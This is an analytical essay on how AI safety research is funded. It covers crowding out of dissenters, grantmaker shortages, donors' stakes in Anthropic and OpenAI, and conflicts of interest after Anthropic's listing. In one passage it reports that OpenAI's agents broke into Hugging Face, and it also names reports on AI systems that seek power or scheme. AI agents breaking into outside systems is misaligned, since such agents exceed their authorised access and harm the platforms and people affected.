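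Later grants provide a partial test of Habryka's account. He listed organisations that he believed could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, including Redwood Research, though he said he was quite uncertain about Redwood. Coefficient Giving has since committed more than $70 million to it. He also listed the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work, but attributed its exclusion to a conflict of interest. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would do so again if the centre needed the money. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to research on the moral standing of AI, and to a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

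Either Habryka's picture was too bleak or the funder relaxed its restrictions, or both. These refusals are mostly not crowding out as defined here, because a donor who wants to avoid controversy is not moving money to a rival agenda. Refusals to fund work on the moral standing of AI may be an exception. Moskovitz worried that talk of conscious machines would lead people to misunderstand the case for AI safety, so he had a reason to avoid one agenda to protect another's reputation.

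Fear of being refused funding could do more damage than actual refusals, because some researchers will keep quiet or choose a safer topic even if the funder would gladly have supported them. Funders could reduce this effect by stating clearly what they will not fund, although those who are criticized every time they explain themselves have a reason to explain less.

### Too few grantmakers

The funder's staff attribute many refusals to a more ordinary cause, their own lack of time. Before the 2025 call opened, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the programme for a year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready for funding.

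Muehlhauser gives four reasons why a group can be short of money even when his organisation thinks well of it:

- The group wants more of its money to come from other donors, which are harder to find.
- It could use more money productively, but not as productively as other grantees could.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and staff cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for an assessment that nobody has time to do.

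Only the second reason involves a judgement that other work is better. In the last two cases, other agendas may still crowd the group out, because they compete with it for staff time.

Suppose a grantmaker has 600 hours a year to assess proposals, and a conventional proposal takes 20 hours while an unusual one takes 60. The grantmaker can assess 30 conventional proposals or 10 unusual ones. Even if unusual proposals are twice as valuable on average, the conventional ones produce more total value, 30 units against 20. Unusual proposals would have to be more than three times as valuable to take priority. A grantmaker with unlimited money and no prejudice against new ideas would therefore still turn away most unusual proposals.

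This suggests that hiring more grantmakers would help dissenters more than adding money would. But Muehlhauser expected his team to spend most of the staff time it gained from one recent round of hiring on developing strategy and finding founders for projects that the team itself thinks necessary. That work would help researchers who send in unexpected proposals much less.

Once Favaloro's team had hired more people and opened its call, the funder's technical safety giving more than tripled in a year, which supports his account of the staff shortage. The increase also suggests that good proposals were less scarce than they had seemed, unless the team lowered its standards or the growth of the field produced many new proposals. Some researchers whom the funder missed in earlier years may have had nobody to read their ideas.

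### Money from elsewhere

A refusal by the largest funder does less harm if a dissenter can get funding elsewhere. Campos and Schiff name two promising agendas that they say at most a few dozen people were pursuing. One is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when none of its models fully describes the world. The other is Open Agency Architecture, a plan for building powerful AI whose behaviour people can check against a formal model. They warn that if early investment is limited, funders may never learn whether approaches like these are promising.

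Open Agency Architecture avoided being crowded out. David Dalrymple, who proposed it, went on to lead ARIA's programme on safety by design. ARIA, a government agency with its own views, thereby turned a tiny agenda into a substantial one. The Alignment Project has given economists and mathematicians with unfamiliar ideas a similar opportunity.

Habryka's own case is also encouraging. After Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support, he began planning the funding platform that became Lightcone Commons, as he described in Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Moskovitz no longer supports Lightcone's other work, but he now gives money away through the platform's judges.

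These examples are skewed towards people with unusual advantages. Dalrymple obtained a government programme, and Habryka already ran a well-known website and knew wealthy donors. A young theorist without such advantages would probably have given up earlier, and would not appear in a list of dissenters who found money elsewhere. A fairer test would be to follow everyone Coefficient Giving turned down in one year and count how many, two years later, had found other funding, changed topic or left the field. If most had moved to topics that the funder had spent the money on, the case for crowding out would be strong.

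### When a leading scientist dies

Medicine offers some evidence of how dominant figures affect newcomers to a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

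After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, which suggests that some good ideas had been held back while the scientist was alive.

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that leading scientists had used control of grants or journals to keep outsiders out of their fields. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still working. Even after a leader died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the leader's close allies held influential positions. The study is better evidence about the influence of a scientist's standing than about the influence of money, because the government's budget for medical research did not depend on any one scientist.

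If AI safety works similarly, people with different ideas might see which developers and funders lead the field and decide to work on something else. But the life scientists had spent decades building their reputations in settled fields, and AI safety is attracting newcomers so quickly that few may know whom to defer to.

The leadership of AI safety has also changed before. Campos and Schiff describe how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which favoured theory, shaped most of the field's early ideas. From about 2015 they lost influence to people who were more optimistic about experiments on existing AI systems, including Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. The theorists who now feel excluded belong to the tradition that once set the agenda, and Open Philanthropy supported the people who displaced them.

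## Funders' financial and personal ties to AI developers

Several funders of outside research have money in AI developers, and some people who shaped these funders' priorities now work for an AI developer. If these ties make funders reluctant to pay for research that could hurt a developer, they would help explain channelling and the crowding out of dissenters.

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that could bias someone's judgement. A grantmaker whose spouse owns shares in a developer has one when assessing a proposal to search that developer's models for hidden goals, even if they assess the proposal fairly. This is different from control over a grantee, which a funder has if it can change what the grantee studies or publishes, for instance by hinting that the next grant depends on the change. A funder may have this kind of control without owning any shares, and a shareholder who hands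 over ten years' money without conditions has very little of it.

### Early investors

Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, were among Anthropic's first investors, and Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on its board. A New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine 2026) reports that they transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, which may or may not be Good Ventures.

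*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the stake at $500 million. Anthropic's valuation rose about 25-fold, from about $60 billion in January 2025 to about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. If the stake was worth $500 million when it was transferred and the nonprofit has sold none of it, it could now be worth up to $12.5 billion, less any dilution from new shares. The Times said only that the stake was worth billions.

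Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, according to the critical essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The round raised $124 million in total, but that figure does not show how much Tallinn invested. Some of the essay's other numbers are unreliable. It gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. Coacci puts Moskovitz and Tuna's total donations at more than $4 billion.

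Tallinn has described his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One critic replied that an investment looks like an endorsement and can make it socially harder for the investor to criticise the company later. The critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, in which case the early investors may have made little difference to its growth.

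On the day Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie to a developer than either of these donors. It owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), which values the stake at about $130 billion. If the Foundation paid for research that led OpenAI to withdraw a model, it might serve its mission while reducing its own wealth.

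### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026. Its plans for giving money away have three parts, all of which depend on the share price.

Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, but it still controls them. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company's filing with the US financial regulator, which describes the fund as a wholly owned subsidiary. Anthropic's board decides who gets the money until it approves another arrangement. The board may also contribute up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by half and stays there.

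Anthropic's employees are the second source. About half of them have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds one or three shares for each one they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, staff have pledged about $23 billion and the company's contribution would add $53 billion.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In its filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders together held about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Sataua based the $80 billion figure on the price from an earlier private sale, and a month later the same pledge was worth about $112 billion.

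| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' pledges |
|---|---:|---:|
| $83.00 (sale to the public) | $70 billion | $112 billion |
| $97.17 (close on the first day) | $82 billion | $131 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74 billion | $118 billion |
| $41.50 (if the sale price halved) | $35 billion | $56 billion |

It is unclear how much of this will go to outside AI safety research. Anthropic has suggested that the fund might address AI's effects on jobs, and says that much of its own safety research will continue inside the company. Employees seem more likely to support outside research, since most early employees came from the AI safety community (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

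Most of the money is also not available yet, because many employees have to wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares, and the founders may have to wait until November. New wealth from the listing therefore cannot explain grants that funders made up to December 2026, although some applicants may already be wary of offending future donors.

### Staff who moved to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive.

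Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on its board from that year until 2021. This gave the funder's staff some formal power over the developer, whereas critics usually fear that developers will gain power over funders.

Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky disclosed the marriage publicly and said that he often opened meetings by mentioning it. He also disclosed that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but none of her OpenAI shares. Disclosure lets other people discount a biased opinion, but doesn't make the opinion less biased. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's new job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. It also criticises the lack of any mechanism to prevent such influence, but Karnofsky no longer runs the organisation, so any influence would have to be informal.

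Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, after nearly seven years at the funder. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he writes that he will help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out that character. He also defends his view of safety-focused people working at AI companies. He says he speaks only for himself and that he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it.

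Carlsmith had led the team that investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. A bias in that work could have affected many grants at once. But the team published long reports so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff could follow their reasoning and find mistakes. Carlsmith's own reports were about AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers. Someone who wanted a job at an AI developer would be unlikely to choose that subject to please it. Individual grant decisions are much harder for outsiders to check, because funders rarely publish their reasons for refusing an application.

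A grantmaker who hopes to work for an AI developer could become biased toward it. If they move there, their former colleagues could also become biased, trusting the developer more because a friend works for it. A funder could look for the first effect by comparing the grants that staff who left for developers approved in their last year with those approved by colleagues who stayed. The second effect would be harder to find, since the friend may also supply accurate information that justifies the trust.

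### If AI shares fall

Some critics worry more about the timing of funding than about bias. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so the money for checking on AI companies will fall if AI shares fall.

Stan's main example is Redwood Research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Redwood could do such work because it had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. That projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If AI safety received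 5% of it, the extra $2 billion a year would more than double the total that Manifund expects for 2026.

The size of the danger depends on how much of a funder's wealth is in AI. If the funder spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, then

fall in grants = share of wealth in AI × fall in AI shares.

If AI investments lost 60% of their value and funders cut grants in proportion to their losses, a funder with 80% of its wealth in AI would give 48% less, and one with 20% would give 12% less. Outsiders do not know how much of each funder's wealth is in AI, although Chen, who raised the question of a crash in November 2026, suspects that the proportion is high for Moskovitz and Tallinn. Moskovitz's older wealth, which came from Facebook, might fall at the same time because Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

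The combined value of the public benefit fund, the staff pledges and the company's matching shares fell from about $156 billion on the first day of trading to $144 billion two trading days later. The $12 billion drop is more than six times what Manifund expects all the funders it tracks to give to AI safety in 2026, though most of that money would probably have gone to other causes.

Safety funders have a reasonable argument for holding AI shares anyway, known as mission hedging. If AI is most dangerous when it advances fastest, and fast advances raise share prices, a funder with AI shares will have the most money when it needs it most. If progress stalls, the funder will have less money, but the need may also be less urgent. The argument fails if shares crash because of a disaster or a scandal at a developer, since funders would then have less money just when outside investigators were most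 needed. It could also fail if the companies lost money while their models kept improving.

The field's worst loss of funding so far came when FTX, whose cryptocurrency business paid for safety grants, collapsed. Avoiding AI shares would not have prevented this loss, because FTX's AI shares gained value. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and after the collapse its administrators sold the stake for $884 million to repay customers.

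A research group can partly protect itself by keeping reserves. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. It kept working by drawing on savings, and the remaining $6.5 million would have covered about two more years of spending at that rate. A funder that fears a crash could therefore pay several years' grants in advance while its shares are worth a lot.

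### Donors who agree without coordinating

In March 2026 a critic published an essay about how Anthropic's wealth would affect the groups that scrutinise it. The critic called the result a "Moloch", meaning a bad outcome that nobody chose. One commenter objected that Anthropic's staff make their own choices and should be held responsible for them.

The essay describes how effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, encouraged people to work on AI safety. Some joined AI developers and became rich, and they will now give money to organisations that others in the movement recommend, including some that evaluate those same developers. Donors who share an employer, friends, information and advisers will tend to support research that is compatible with the employer's plans, even if they are not greedy and do not discuss their donations with one another.

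If 1,000 Anthropic employees each gave away $1 million a year, and each had a 5% chance of choosing a group that campaigns to halt AI development, such groups could expect $50 million a year. If the same money belonged to people in other industries who chose such groups 15% of the time, the groups could expect $150 million. This difference would arise without any coordination among donors. But $50 million might still be far more than these groups have now, so new AI wealth could increase their budgets while reducing their share of the field's funding.

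The field relies on a few shared advisers, which could strengthen the effect. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety.

A commenter on the essay added that the similarity among employees begins with hiring, because Anthropic attracted people who already believed in its approach. This supports the prediction that employees will donate to similar work, but weakens the claim that their financial interests explain it. Someone who believed in 2021 that safety research needs frontier models may fund such research in 2027 because of that belief, and would have done so even without owning shares.

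The critic made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will supply a dominant part, perhaps over 40%, of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

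The first prediction could easily come true without any convergence. If the funders that Manifund tracks kept giving $1.85 billion a year, another $1.2 billion from Anthropic's staff would be enough to reach 40%. That is less than 2% of what the staff pledges and matching shares were worth at $95 a share. The second prediction is more informative, but groups that call for binding limits might also grow slowly because they are less effective. A better test would be to give donors with and without AI wealth the same applications and compare their choices. The third prediction proves little by itself because, as the critic admits, METR could thrive or struggle for unrelated reasons.

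The critic writes that it would count against the essay's argument if more than half of funding came from outside the industry, or if research led to binding limits on Anthropic. The critic also concedes that government funding is growing and that foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund AI safety. Funders may also have safeguards that the critic doesn't know about, and some employees of AI developers may give to campaigners who oppose their employer.

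Events since then suggest that people in the field are far from unanimous. Nolan describes prominent safety researchers breaking openly with Anthropic before it went public. On the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. This is good evidence that shared origins do not guarantee agreement, but Coxon had already left, and the prediction is about people who stay, keep their shares and decide where to donate them.

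### Whether donated shares still create a conflict

Defenders reply that donors gain nothing from protecting the value of money they have pledged to charity, because it is no longer theirs. This is a fairly good defence of Moskovitz and Tuna, who have transferred their stake. It is much weaker for Anthropic's founders, who can withdraw their pledges and will keep a fifth of their shares even if they fulfil them. It hardly works for the Public Benefit Fund while Anthropic owns it.

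Even an irrevocable gift of shares leaves the donor with a motive for bias. If the shares double in value, a donor who wants to prevent malaria can buy twice as many bed nets, and so has a reason to hope that nothing damages the company. Donors may find this bias harder to notice than greed because the motive is good. The nonprofit could remove most of the bias by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments, but it would also give up the hedge described above.

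Founders can also keep power after giving shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share with no financial value that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. Anthropic has a partial safeguard, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can appoint most of its directors. Funders could similarly let people without AI shares decide on grants to groups that evaluate developers.

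### Whether funders pay for criticism

A second defence is that funders with ties to developers have paid for work that embarrasses those developers. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI is an example, but it is a poor test because Moskovitz had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders, and the nonprofit that received the couple's Anthropic shares would, if anything, gain from trouble at a competitor. A funder acting out of financial self-interest would therefore support OpenAI's critics generously. A better test is whether funders pay people to criticise the companies they have invested in.

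SaferAI, which scores twelve AI companies on how well they manage risks, comes close. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Tallinn as its main funder and says an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. (The essay counts three downgrades, but these scores show two.)

Tallinn's investment evidently did not stop SaferAI from giving Anthropic poor marks. But SaferAI still ranked Anthropic first, and a biased assessor could give every company low marks while putting a favourite at the top. SaferAI publishes its method, so assessors with no ties to any developer could score the same companies and see whether they get the same ranking. If they did, there would be much less reason to think the conflict of interest had affected SaferAI's ranking.

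Past grants to campaigners are weaker evidence that funders are independent of AI developers. Coacci reports that Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Whether researchers should refuse the money

The most practical defence of accepting money from funders with ties to AI is that refusing it would leave less research. By most counts, Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of philanthropic funding, and no donor without such ties has offered to replace it. If Redwood had turned down its grant, OpenAI might have had fewer qualified outsiders to call on, or relied more on its own staff.

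Few critics want researchers to refuse all such money, so this argument answers only a minority of them. Two critiques propose changes that would not require any laboratory to close. The March essay calls for enough independent funding that the field could produce findings that threaten its richest donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls for safeguards like those in drug research, including compulsory disclosure and independent review.

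Independent funding does not remove every source of developer influence. METR sought and found donors outside the usual group of AI safety funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, but it can test unreleased models only if OpenAI and Anthropic let it. It could lose that access by publishing a harsh report, regardless of who funds it.

Funding from sources without ties to AI developers is scarce, and it would do the most good in groups that evaluate particular companies, where a donor's shares are most likely to matter. A mathematician who studies what any learning system can do needs it less, because no plausible theorem would help Anthropic more than OpenAI. Governments could fund company evaluations while donors with AI shares funded more general research. Anthropic has promised to publish the governance of its Public Benefit Fund in the coming months, and could decide then whether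 its own board will choose the recipients.
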